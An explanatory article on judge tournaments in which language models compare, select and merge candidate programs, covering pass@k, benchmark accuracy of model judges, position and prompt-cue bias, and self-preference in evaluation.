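# Tournaments of language-model judges for selecting and merging candidate code

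## What is a judge tournament for code?

A judge tournament is a procedure for getting one good program from many attempts at the same task. Language models first write several complete programs, called *candidates*. Language models acting as *judges* then compare the candidates, usually without running them. The system keeps the winners, has a model rewrite or merge them, and repeats the cycle.

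Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same request sent twenty times can return twenty different programs, and on a hard task only three of them may work. With a complete test suite (a collection of inputs together with the outputs that a correct program must return), finding a working program is easy, because any program that passes will do. Often no such suite exists. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early code model Codex, gives the example of autocomplete, where the user types a description, has no tests, and wants to see one suggestion. Comprehensive suites and the environments in which to run them also take a good deal of human effort to build, according to *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Human reviewers are not an easy substitute, since 84% of software-engineering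 researchers in a survey cited by that paper agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialist knowledge it requires.

### The gap between one try and the whole pool

The possible gain from choosing well is the difference between two numbers. *Pass@1* is the chance that a randomly chosen candidate is correct. The *oracle score* is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate in the pool. It is named after an imaginary selector that knows the tests and always picks a correct program when there is one, so no real selector can do better with the same pool.

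In a hypothetical pool of 20 candidates for one problem, 3 are correct, so pass@1 is 15% and the oracle score is 100%. If a second problem is added and all 20 of its candidates are wrong, average pass@1 over the two problems falls to 7.5% and the oracle score falls to 50%. Better judging can't solve the second problem because none of its candidates is correct, so solving it would require new programs.

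Between the two measures lies *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k candidates is correct. For a problem with n candidates of which c are correct, Chen and colleagues estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that all k draws are wrong. For the pool with 3 correct programs out of 20, five draws give 1 − 6,188/15,504, about 60%. At k = 20 the formula returns the oracle's result.

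Real gaps are about this large. Chen and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and at least one of 100 samples passed for 77.5% of them. Picking the sample the model had given the highest average probability, which requires no tests, solved 44.5%, closing roughly a sixth of the gap between 37.7% and 77.5%.

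Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, split the problem into two parts: *coverage*, whether the pool contains a correct answer, and *precision*, whether anyone can identify it. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub, 250 attempts per issue raised the share that an open model solved from 15.9% to 56%, but the correct solutions were identified using the repositories' own unit tests. Where no automatic check was available, more samples hardly helped. On mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority voting or trained scoring models selected the answers, the larger of the two gains in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%. This result applies to code only by analogy.

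Stronger models have not closed the gap between pass@1 and the oracle score. In *OpenDeepThink*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 192 competition programming problems and found a pass@1 of 61% and an oracle score of 83% for pools of 20. On the hardest third of the problems, the figures were 11% and 50%. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), a study of models that reconstruct source code from compiled programs, reports a gap of 16.3 to 33.4 percentage points between random choice and the oracle across four configurations. Enlarging the pool does not by itself help the user. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), which concerns programs for industrial controllers, going from five candidates to eight raised the oracle score and used 38.8% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill), but the pass rate of the selected programs did not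 improve.

A judge is meant to close that gap, but even a fairly good one closes only part of it. Suppose a judge reads the 20 programs in the invented pool one at a time, approving 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. On average, it approves 2.4 of the 3 correct programs and 3.4 of the 17 wrong ones. A random pick from the approved programs is then correct about 40% of the time, which is much better than the 15% for the whole pool but still far from certain. When correct programs are rarer, wrong ones make up a larger share of those approved.

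### One round, step by step

A *round* consists of judging the candidates, selecting among them and producing new ones. Papers also call it a generation or a cycle. Before the first round, the system fills the candidate pool. It typically does this by sending the same task to one model many times or to several models at once, in separate conversations so that no attempt copies another.

Judging comes next and takes two main forms. In *pointwise judging*, the judge receives one candidate and gives it a score or a pass/fail verdict. In *pairwise judging*, it receives two and names the better one. He et al. list a third form, listwise judging, in which the judge ranks more than two candidates at once. Pointwise judging needs only one call per candidate, but judges tend to give generous scores that fail to separate good programs from bad. Pairwise judging forces a choice, and the number of comparisons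 depends on how many pairs the system tries. Comparing all possible pairs among 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons, whereas a knockout bracket takes 19. A judge can also return its reasons and suggestions for improvement, which many systems reuse later in the round. A *committee* is a group of judges whose verdicts the system combines. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed using a panel of diverse models in this way to evaluate model output in general.

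The system must then turn the verdicts into a ranking. A bracket does this by elimination. *GRACE* (2026), a system that writes data-analysis programs, stops its bracket when two programs remain, and a final judge examines both along with a preview of their results. *AutoSG* (2026) ranks candidate optimisation programs by Elo, the rating method used in chess, without running any of them on a test instance. Other systems fit a *Bradley–Terry model*, which estimates one strength score per candidate from the record of wins and losses.

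The system then uses the ranking to select which programs to keep. OpenDeepThink, for instance, keeps the top quarter unchanged and discards the bottom quarter. It also has the model write a new version of each program in the top three quarters, so a pool of 20 yields 5 old programs and 15 new ones.

New candidates come from rewriting or merging. Rewriting starts from one candidate and usually uses the criticism it received. In GRACE, a program that lost a match is revised using the critique from that match, while the two finalists get individual advice from the final judge. *Merging* means writing a new program from parts or ideas of two or more candidates, and is also called hybridising, crossover, aggregation or fusion. *MLE-World* (2026), which deals with programs for machine-learning experiments, treats selecting and merging as separate algorithms over the same pool. For a pool of four,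 the elimination version makes three comparisons and returns one of the programs unchanged. The fusion version gives the model all four plans and programs, along with a prediction of what each program would print, and asks for a fifth program. This new program can be better or worse than all four, whereas elimination can at most return the best of them.

The cycle then repeats, and the designer has two more choices to make. The first is what the models see at the start of each new round. With a *context reset*, they start with an empty conversation and work only from what the system passes on. The second is the *stopping rule*, which determines when the system ends the rounds. A good stopping rule would end them at *saturation*, the point after which further rounds bring no measurable gain.

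### Emanuel's coding tournament

Jeffrey Emanuel, who publishes on GitHub as Dicklesworthstone, released *LLM Multi-Round Coding Tournament* in March 2025. It is a small open-source example of the idea, and it is instructive because it omits a step that its name seems to imply.

The user supplies a coding challenge and, optionally, a file of test data; the example in the repository is a messy spreadsheet file. The program sends the challenge to several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. In each later round, it builds a new prompt from the previous round's solutions, and each model writes an improved version that combines their strengths. A language model extracts the code from each reply and packages it as a runnable Python class. The program runs a fixed number of rounds, five by default. It then gives the user every solution, filed by round, and a report with test results and measurements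 such as execution time, the number of functions and decision points, and signs of error handling.

In the README, Emanuel describes no judge, ranking or elimination, despite the project's tagline, "There can be only one". The tests and measurements go into reports for the user, and Emanuel gives them no part in deciding which solutions enter the next round. The project is therefore a merging cycle, and a tournament only in a loose sense. Each model must assess the others' work to decide what to take from it, but the models don't give a verdict that anyone could record or check. The design also doesn't protect a good program. If a blend in the fourth round breaks something that worked in the third, the older version survives only in its folder, and a person has to find it.

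Emanuel's project is a demonstration. As of the end of June 2025, Ecosyste.ms (2025), a public index of open-source software, listed the repository's latest change as about four hours after its creation on 23 March. Emanuel writes of pushing generated code "toward unprecedented quality and efficiency", but the README contains no comparison that could support this. A controlled experiment would compare the tournament with independent attempts that use the same number of model calls, repeat both procedures over many tasks, and score the final programs with tests that no model had seen.

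### Where the method comes from

Judge tournaments combine three earlier ideas: language models as evaluators, self-refinement and evolutionary search. The practice of using a language model as an evaluator took its name from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Preference is the right measure for the chatbot answers in that study, but a reader can like a program that is wrong. Software researchers still adopted the practice quickly, and He and colleagues count one study in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 26 in the first eight months of 2025. In self-refinement systems such as Self-Refine and Reflexion, also from 2023, a model repeatedly criticises and revises an answer. Zhou and colleagues note that such self-correction often makes answers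 worse without outside feedback, as Huang and colleagues demonstrated in 2023. Comparing rival candidates is partly a response to this problem, since a difference between two programs can expose an error that is hard to notice in either alone. The idea of keeping a population of programs, some of which survive and are used to produce new ones, comes from evolutionary search, particularly Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

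In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes variants of existing programs, and ordinary software runs and scores each one. A judge tournament keeps this loop but replaces the scoring software with a model's judgment, so it can be used for tasks where nobody has written a scorer or could write one. When a scorer measures the right thing, the search keeps its best program until another scores higher, so a long run may waste money but can't end with a worse program than it had already found. A judge tournament lacks this guarantee because the choice of the best program depends on the model's judgment. A mistaken verdict can eliminate the only correct program in the pool, and the next round will then build on the incorrect programs that remain.

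### Verdict, memory and stopping point

*Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of model judges in software engineering, sums up earlier studies by calling the use of model judges "promising but fragile", with decisions that depend on the model, the task format and the prompt wording. *Position bias* is a change of verdict caused by the order in which the judge receives the candidates. *Test-retest consistency* measures how often a judge gives the same verdict when asked the identical question again. *Self-preference* means that a judge rates its own output higher than its quality warrants, and *family preference* is the same fault towards related models. Averaging over more comparisons reduces random error but does not remove a bias that all the comparisons share.

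A model that sees the whole history at the start of a round may keep patching an approach that was wrong from the beginning, while one that sees none of it may repeat a mistake that a judge has already pointed out. Designers have handled this differently. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) recomputes its ranking each round from every comparison made so far, whereas GRACE sends new criticism to each candidate so that no model retries on outdated feedback.

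Pairwise judging makes it hard to decide when to stop because its verdicts are relative. Every round produces a winner whether or not any program has improved, and if the judge favors longer or more elaborate code, its verdicts can suggest progress indefinitely. A fixed number of rounds, such as Emanuel's five, avoids the question but is arbitrary. On an easy task, the first round may already contain a correct program, and each further rewrite could break it.

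## How often does a judge pick the better program?

When one of two programs is correct and the other is faulty, the best judges with published results pick the correct one in roughly 80 to 86% of comparisons. On the hardest pairs the figure is closer to 60%, and several judges from 2024 and early 2025 did barely better than chance overall. The results also depend on which model wrote the programs and on small details of the prompt.

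### Accuracy, order and repetition

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the results of hidden tests, which the judge can't see. Two other measures show whether the judge is consistent, but not whether it is right. Swap agreement is how often the judge picks the same program after the two programs change places in the prompt, and test-retest consistency is how often it does so when the same prompt is repeated unchanged.

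Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. One program is three lines long and correct. The other has input checks, comments and a helper function, but it starts its running maximum at zero, so it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. A judge that favours thorough-looking code picks the faulty program every time, whichever program it sees first. On this pair, its swap agreement and test-retest consistency are both 100%, and its accuracy is 0%. A judge that always picks the first program it sees would also have 100% test-retest consistency, but its swap agreement would be 0% and its accuracy over both orders 50%.

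Accuracy can mislead if the test set is lopsided. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) gives the example of UOJ-Bench, where the programs used to test fault-finding are all faulty, so a judge that rejected everything would score 100%. The paper's own test set therefore mixes accepted and rejected programs. Pairwise benchmarks avoid the problem by putting exactly one correct program in each pair, but they leave out pairs of two wrong programs, which are common in a tournament. In a pool of 20 programs with 3 correct ones, 136 of the 190 possible pairs contain two wrong programs and only 51 contain one of each kind. Benchmark accuracy therefore covers about a quarter of the possible comparisons on such a problem. In OpenDeepThink, Zhou and colleagues tell the judge that if both programs look wrong, it should choose the one that needs fewer changes, but pass/fail tests can't check that choice.

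### Scores on CodeJudgeBench

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs drawn from a collection of 1,055 competition programming problems. The judge chooses between two programs in 2,103 pairs, between two repairs of a faulty program in 2,409, and between two test cases, one of which has the wrong expected output, in 840. Strong models wrote the programs and repairs, so the mistakes tend to be subtle. The problems' own tests determined which program or repair was correct. General-purpose judges were prompted to write their own solution first, compare both candidates with it and name a winner, with no ties allowed. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the accuracy of eight of the 26 judges.

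| Judge | Choosing between programs | Hard program pairs only | Average over the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 62.2% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2% | 56.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 49.3% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 75.9% | 51.8% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 47.8% | 65.6% |
| Prometheus-14B | 59.1% | 43.4% | 57.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 43.9% | 59.1% |
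| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.2% | 43.4% | 54.8% |

The main difference between strong and weak judges is whether they reason at length before answering. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that does, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not, and Prometheus, a model trained specifically to evaluate other models. Jiang and colleagues classed pairs as hard when few strong judges got them right, so the scores below 50% on hard pairs follow partly from that definition.

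A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on about 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on only about 73% of those it had written itself. A tournament that uses one strong model both to write and to judge programs faces the harder case, because the faulty programs were that model's own best attempts.

A judge also has more chances to err when a correct program has to beat several faulty ones. In a separate test with five candidates per problem, Jiang and colleagues counted a success only when the judge preferred the correct program to every incorrect one. On programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded 44% of the time. On programs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time.

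The order of the programs changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer the second option on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B chose better between programs when the correct one came first, and between repairs when the correct one came second. Order affected Gemini 2.5 Pro the least.

Judges often miss faults that show up only when the code runs. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code completion, compared a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge with human raters on 450 completions and found 50 large disagreements. The judge's score was too high in 31 of them. In 19 of these, the code looked plausible but contained a small logical error, such as a loop that stopped one step early. In the other 12, the judge had rewarded code that nobody had asked for. Judges can also miss invalid code. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), judges that read answers without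 running them barely distinguished between versions of a small model whose code often was not valid Python, while running the code distinguished them clearly.

### Notes in the prompt

*Bias in the Loop* reused CodeJudgeBench's pairs to measure how much a judge's verdict on the same two programs changes with the prompt. It tested three judges, which were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and a GPT model accessed through OpenAI's paid API. Of the twelve cues tested, one was the order of the two programs. The other eleven were short notes that favoured or described the first program, whether or not it was correct. For example, a note might claim that the program followed an expert handbook, that 90% of developers preferred its style, or that it came from a well-known model.

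One note described the first program as a refined revision and the second as the original draft. Such labels matter for tournaments because the pool after the first round usually contains both old and rewritten programs, and a prompt could easily reveal which is which. Another note described the first program's author as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant. The table shows the effect of both notes on the small judges when they chose between two programs. The averages are of the two columns before them.

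| Judge and note | Accuracy, correct program first | Accuracy, correct program second | Average | Same verdict on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no note | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, "refined" | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, no note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, "refined" | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% | 77.4% |
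| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% | 86.1% |

Labeling a program "refined" made the judges pick it more often but did not make either judge better at finding the correct program. Qwen2.5-Coder picked the first program in about 58% of comparisons without a note and about 85% when that program had the label. An experimenter who always put the correct program first would have seen accuracy rise by 26 points and might have concluded that the new prompt was better.

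The confident-tone note is also a real example of a judge being consistent but inaccurate. With it, Qwen2.5-Coder repeated its verdict 86% of the time, up from 59%, but its average accuracy was about that of a coin toss. Its verdicts matched more often because, when uncertain, it relied on the note in both runs.

A note's effect is hard to predict from its wording. Describing the first program as "extended, highly detailed" made Qwen2.5-Coder choose it less often, and accuracy fell from 61% to 30% when that program was correct. On one hard pair whose correct program came first, adding the sentence about a confident tone raised the probability Qwen2.5-Coder gave the correct answer from 0.012 to 0.707, enough to reverse its verdict.

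With no note, test-retest consistency varied widely by task. Qwen3-4B repeated its verdict on 84% of program pairs, 91% of repair pairs and 71% of test-case pairs. The GPT judge's figures were 85%, 93% and 70%, and Qwen2.5-Coder's were 59%, 66% and 50%. Random verdicts would match 50% of the time. Qwen3-4B returned a usable verdict on only 44% of its inputs. It often kept writing until it ran out of space, or started solving the task instead of judging it. The accuracy figures exclude inputs without a usable verdict.

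The study reports the GPT judge's accuracy only for cases where the correct answer came first. With no note, accuracy was 80% on programs, 83% on repairs and 77.46% on test cases. The "refined" label raised it to 89% on programs and 93% on repairs but left it almost unchanged on test cases. The largest drop was on test cases, where a distraction note saying that the first answer included "rich formatting and engaging trivia" lowered accuracy to 60.96%, while test-retest consistency rose from 70% to 82%. The paper's introduction says that accuracy fell from 77.46% to 62.51% under distraction, but the detailed results list 62.51% for the note about a well-known model.

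The GPT accuracy figures have a more serious problem. With the correct answer first, each one equals the corresponding Qwen3-4B figure plus an amount that is fixed for each task: 12.48 points for programs, 8.50 for repairs and 19.03 for test cases. This holds to the second decimal place in all 36 combinations of task and prompt. On programs, for example, Qwen3-4B scores 67.50% and GPT 79.98% with no note, and 76.72% and 89.20% with the "refined" label. Two models tested separately would almost certainly not differ by exactly the same amount every time. Unless the pattern has an innocent explanation, the GPT results are not independent evidence that a large commercial model reacts to these notes as a small one does.

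The results for the two small Qwen models apply only partly to current judges. CodeJudgeBench found order effects in a much stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the size of these effects varies widely, even between the two Qwen models. The 26-point swing from the "refined" label therefore can't be used to predict how a frontier model of late 2026 would respond. Designers can still leave the label out of the prompt without waiting for a better measurement, since doing so has no downside. Small models can also be good judges. *JURIST* (2026) trained a small model specifically for pairwise voting on code. When it chose among programs by DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, its selections solved 84.7% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems. That was 7.6 points more than OpenAI's o4-mini achieved by solving the problems directly.

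### Agreement with developers

Competition problems come with full descriptions and reliable tests, which everyday programming often lacks. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used developers' choices instead, testing whether 13 judges could predict which of two suggestions a developer had picked. The study used about 500 pairs from each of three settings: autocomplete in a code editor, edits made on instruction, and programming by chat.

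Mittal and colleagues report overall accuracy, which covers all pairs, and position-consistent accuracy, which covers only the pairs where the judge picked the same program in both orders. On autocomplete, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.6% overall and 68.1% on consistent pairs, and GPT-5 scored 54.2% and 62.7%. They report a gap between the two scores of 8 to 24 points for general-purpose models, although their detailed results include a 39-point gap for Llama-3.1-70B on chat. For models trained as judges, the gap was 10 to 45 points.

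The overall scores appear to count a verdict as a miss if it changes with the order of the programs, since many scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing. If so, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same verdict in both orders on about 82% of the autocomplete pairs, while Llama-3.1-70B did so on only about 42% of the chat pairs. Order can therefore affect the verdicts of larger models too, even without artificial notes in the prompt.

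Even on consistent verdicts, the best judge in each setting was only 6 to 18 points above chance. Some of the shortfall reflects disagreement among people. When other programmers judged 30 of the examples, their majority matched the original developer's choice 83% of the time for autocomplete, 67% for edits and 70% for chat. In chat, judges favored longer explanations than developers did. In autocomplete, they gave more weight than developers to whether the code worked and less to whether it was clear. The difference in autocomplete is acceptable in a tournament meant to find correct code, but the preference for long explanations is more worrying because it rewards a program for the text around it.

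### Judging one program or two

A judge that sees one program at a time needs a standard for what counts as good enough, and studies have found that standard too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

Zhou and colleagues found that a language-model judge was too lenient when it assessed programs one at a time. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge 500 pairs of programs from about 60 informatics olympiad problems, where each pair contained one accepted and one rejected program. When the judge saw the programs separately, it approved 96.4% of the correct ones but rejected only 62.2% of the wrong ones, and it got both verdicts right on 59.2% of the pairs. When it saw the two programs together, it picked the correct one 86.2% of the time. Their explanation is that judges lean towards approval when they assess programs individually, while a comparison needs no fixed standard.

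Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite error, in which models reject correct programs. They gave five models correct and faulty versions of more than 700 small programs and asked whether each met its written requirements. When GPT-4o answered only yes or no, it rejected 26% of the correct programs in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. When it also had to explain a rejection and propose a fix, it rejected 73%. It accepted 2% of the faulty programs under the yes-or-no prompt and none under the longer one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected more than half of the correct programs in MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, under each of the three prompts tested. Jin and Chen also classified the reasons given for 4,190 mistaken rejections. In 48% the reason was a logic flaw that didn't exist, and in 14% it was a requirement that had never been stated.

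The two results are compatible. Jin and Chen's faulty programs mostly contain one planted bug in a short function, while Zhou and colleagues' are failed attempts at hard problems, which can look right throughout. The studies also use different models and prompts. Pairwise judging helps whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, because the judge usually applies the same standard to both programs. If it judged them separately, it would pass both or fail both and give no reason to choose between them, but it can still use their differences when it sees them together.

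Comparing 86% with 59% overstates the benefit of pairwise judging, because a pointwise judge must get two verdicts right while a pairwise judge must make only one correct choice. The pointwise judge gave both programs the same verdict in about 40% of the pairs. If a coin toss had settled those ties, pointwise judging would have found the correct program about 79% of the time, which leaves pairwise judging about 7 points ahead.

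CodeJudgeBench leads to a similar estimate. When its judges scored programs separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs ended in a tie. QwQ-32B gave the correct program the higher score in 46% of pairs and the lower score in 7%. If its ties were settled by coin toss, it would pick the correct program about 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it judged the programs in pairs. Asking the pointwise question many times also breaks ties, because the number of approvals gives a finer score. On the hardest third of their problems, Zhou and colleagues found a correct program 26% of the time with 14 pointwise votes per candidate and 23% with a ranking from four comparisons per candidate, but the pointwise votes took seven times as many calls to the judge. Pairwise judging therefore tends to get more out of each call, but pointwise judging can do better with enough calls.

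### Swapping, dropping and repeating

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge about each pair twice, in opposite orders, and combine the verdicts. If the judge picks whichever program comes first, its verdicts conflict and the pair ends in a tie. This doubles the number of calls. Zhou and colleagues instead choose the order of each comparison at random, which needs no extra calls. Random ordering turns a steady bias into random error, which becomes small only when each program takes part in many comparisons.

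Swapping the order of the programs does not correct a judge's preference for something attached to one of them. In the experiments on notes, the note stayed with the first position, but in a tournament a label such as "refined" or "from round 3" would move with its program. The judge could then prefer the labelled program in both orders, and the swap test would show perfect agreement. The remedy is to remove names, round numbers and histories before judging, but to keep the writer's explanation and comments. Across 12 judges in CodeJudgeBench, average accuracy was 71.4% when the judge saw the writer's full reply, 70.3% when it saw only the code with its comments, and 69.3% without comments.

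A stricter approach is to drop any verdict that changes when the two programs are shown in the opposite order. This raises measured accuracy, but a tournament still has to decide the dropped pairs somehow. In the developer comparison, dropping them raises Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on autocomplete from 55.6% to 68.1%. If a coin toss then decided those pairs, the combined verdicts would match the developer's choice about 65% of the time over the whole set. The dropped pairs are also likely to be the difficult ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, Qwen3-4B's test-retest consistency on programs was 92% for easy pairs and 77% for hard ones. A system that drops unstable verdicts may therefore have the least information about the close contests that decide which program wins.

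Repeated votes reduce random error, and a judge's consistency across repeats gives a rough estimate of how much. Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict twice on 83.6% of program pairs. If every pair were equally noisy, each verdict would have about a 9% chance of differing from the judge's usual answer, because two verdicts agree with probability 0.91² + 0.09², or about 0.84. Unlimited votes would then raise its accuracy from 71% to about 76%. Its usual answer is wrong on the remaining 24% of pairs, so more votes would not help there. Repeated votes also help only if the judge's replies vary. Zhou and colleagues run their pairwise judge at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most likely words, so asking again would usually produce the same answer.

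In the largest-number example, neither swapping the order of the programs nor voting over repeated judgments would keep the three-line program from losing. The judge prefers its rival in either order and on every repeat, so there are no inconsistent verdicts to drop, and the majority vote is wrong.

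## Do judges favour their own code, and does a mixed committee help?

Some judges rate their own output more highly than it deserves. The measured effect on code is small, and the evidence for it comes mainly from one study of older models. The effect is clearer on chat and medical answers. Mixing judges from several model families dilutes the bias, but the committee corrects fewer mistakes than expected for its size because language models often make the same ones.

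Self-preference matters only when the pool has more than one author. If one model wrote all 20 candidates and also judges them, each candidate gets roughly the same benefit and the ranking doesn't change. The bias can change the result when the pool includes programs by several models or by a person, or when the judge's model has rewritten only some of the candidates.

### Telling bias from quality

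A judge may pick its own code often because it is biased or because its code is better, and the raw count of picks can't distinguish the two. Suppose a model and a rival each write one program for 100 tasks, and the model, acting as judge, picks its own program 70 times. If its program was better on 70 tasks, the judge may have made no mistakes. If it was better on only 50, the judge wrongly picked its own program at least 20 times.

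*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from medical question answering. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the study's eight judges together also put Opus first by a wide margin, so it would have won most of those comparisons under any judge. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even though it preferred them only 18.8% of the time.

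Separating bias from quality therefore takes an outside measure of quality. For code, hidden tests can supply one. For chat answers there are no tests, so researchers use other models or people. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, combine the verdicts of three other models into what they call a gold judgment, and define the DBG score as

DBG = share of pairs in which the judge prefers its own answer − share in which the gold judgment prefers that answer

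In one of the comparisons on chat prompts, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B. It preferred them in 52.3% of pairs, while the gold judgment preferred them in 54.5%. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0%, so without the gold judgment, the difference between the two judges would look like mild favouritism by Qwen.

A high DBG score can reflect poor judging rather than bias. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points against the same rival, and the 14B version only 2.1. A judge that chose at random would award itself half of all pairs, so if the gold judgment gave its answers 8% of the wins, it would score 42 without any preference for itself. The fall in the score with model size may therefore mostly reflect better judging. The gold judgment is also imperfect, and matched human annotators' choices on 74 of 100 pairs.

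Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings and a regression, which estimates several influences on a score at once. Leaving out a term for the criterion being rated, their model is

judge's score = judge's general leniency + β × human score + γ (if the output is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a related model) + error

Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, γ is self-preference and λ is family preference. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the leniency term is zero, the judge scores its own answer 0.65 and an unrelated model's answer 0.40, even though people rate both at 0.5. Generosity towards all models raises the leniency term and leaves γ unchanged.

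### Evidence from code

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models write Java and Python functions for CoderEval, a benchmark with tests. Each model then judged all the functions, including its own and the human reference solutions, as correct or wrong without running them. That came to 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. For each pairing of judge and author, they calculated a bias coefficient:

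bias = (sum of verdicts − sum of test outcomes) / number of functions

A verdict of "correct" and a passed test each count as 1, and a verdict of "incorrect" and a failed test each count as 0. If a judge approves seven functions out of ten and only four pass, its bias is +0.3. A judge can have zero bias and still be inaccurate, for example if it rejects five working functions and approves five broken ones.

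The table gives the Java results for the five judges that Crupi and colleagues considered most reliable. They report that the Python results are similar.

| Judge | Own code | Code by the other seven models | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | +0.41 | +0.19 to +0.35 | −0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +0.13 | 0.00 to +0.14 | −0.72 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | +0.24 | +0.28 to +0.36 | −0.36 |
| CodeLlama 13B | +0.26 | +0.29 to +0.43 | −0.42 |
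| CodeLlama 34B | +0.37 | +0.41 to +0.53 | −0.27 |

Only GPT-4 overrated its own code more than it overrated any other model's. The three open models overrated their own code the least. GPT-4's next highest figure, +0.35, was for code by GPT-3.5, a related model. These differences partly reflect how lenient each judge is in general and how generously all five judges rate a given model's code. After allowing for both, GPT-4 overrated its own code by about 0.10 more than expected and GPT-3.5's by about 0.03 more, while the other four judges' figures for their own code ranged from 0.04 below expected to about as expected. Crupi and colleagues found GPT-4's self-preference statistically significant but classed its size as negligible.

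The coefficient does not fully control for code quality. On Java, GPT-4 approved 72% of the working functions and 50% of the broken ones. With those rates and no favouritism, its bias would be +0.34 towards an author whose code passes 20% of the time and +0.11 towards one whose code passes 50%, so weaker authors look more favoured. If GPT-4 wrote better code than the other models, as seems likely, its coefficient of +0.41 understates how much it favours its own code. Comparing approval rates separately for working and broken functions would avoid the problem.

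The same arithmetic explains part of the last column. Crupi and colleagues kept only problems whose human solution passed the tests, so the coefficient for human code could not rise above zero, however favourably a judge rated it. GPT-4's −0.47 means that it rejected 47% of the working human functions, compared with 28% of all working Java functions. Human code did fare worse, and Crupi and colleagues suggest that it may seem less natural to the models. But it also included solutions to problems that the models had failed to solve, and those may be harder to judge.

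All of these judges are several generations old and were poor at the task. GPT-4's agreement with the Java tests, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The study therefore gives little guidance on how strongly a judge of late 2026 would favour its own programs.

### Evidence from chat and medicine

Newer and larger studies have measured whether judges favour their own answers, but not on code. Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected answers from nine models to 596 question-answering and summarisation prompts, and had three people rate each one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings predicted. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral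 judges did not.

The self-preference was roughly 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. That is small, but about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could reverse their order. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more biased on logical correctness, the criterion closest to what a code judge has to decide, than on the other criteria. However, if a judge likes long answers more than people do and its own answers are long, its preference for length can show up in the regression as self-preference.

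*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference in a panel of four open model families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Every family judged every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 chat prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives figures that closely follow the quality of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95. By that measure, Qwen looks heavily biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi looks unbiased.

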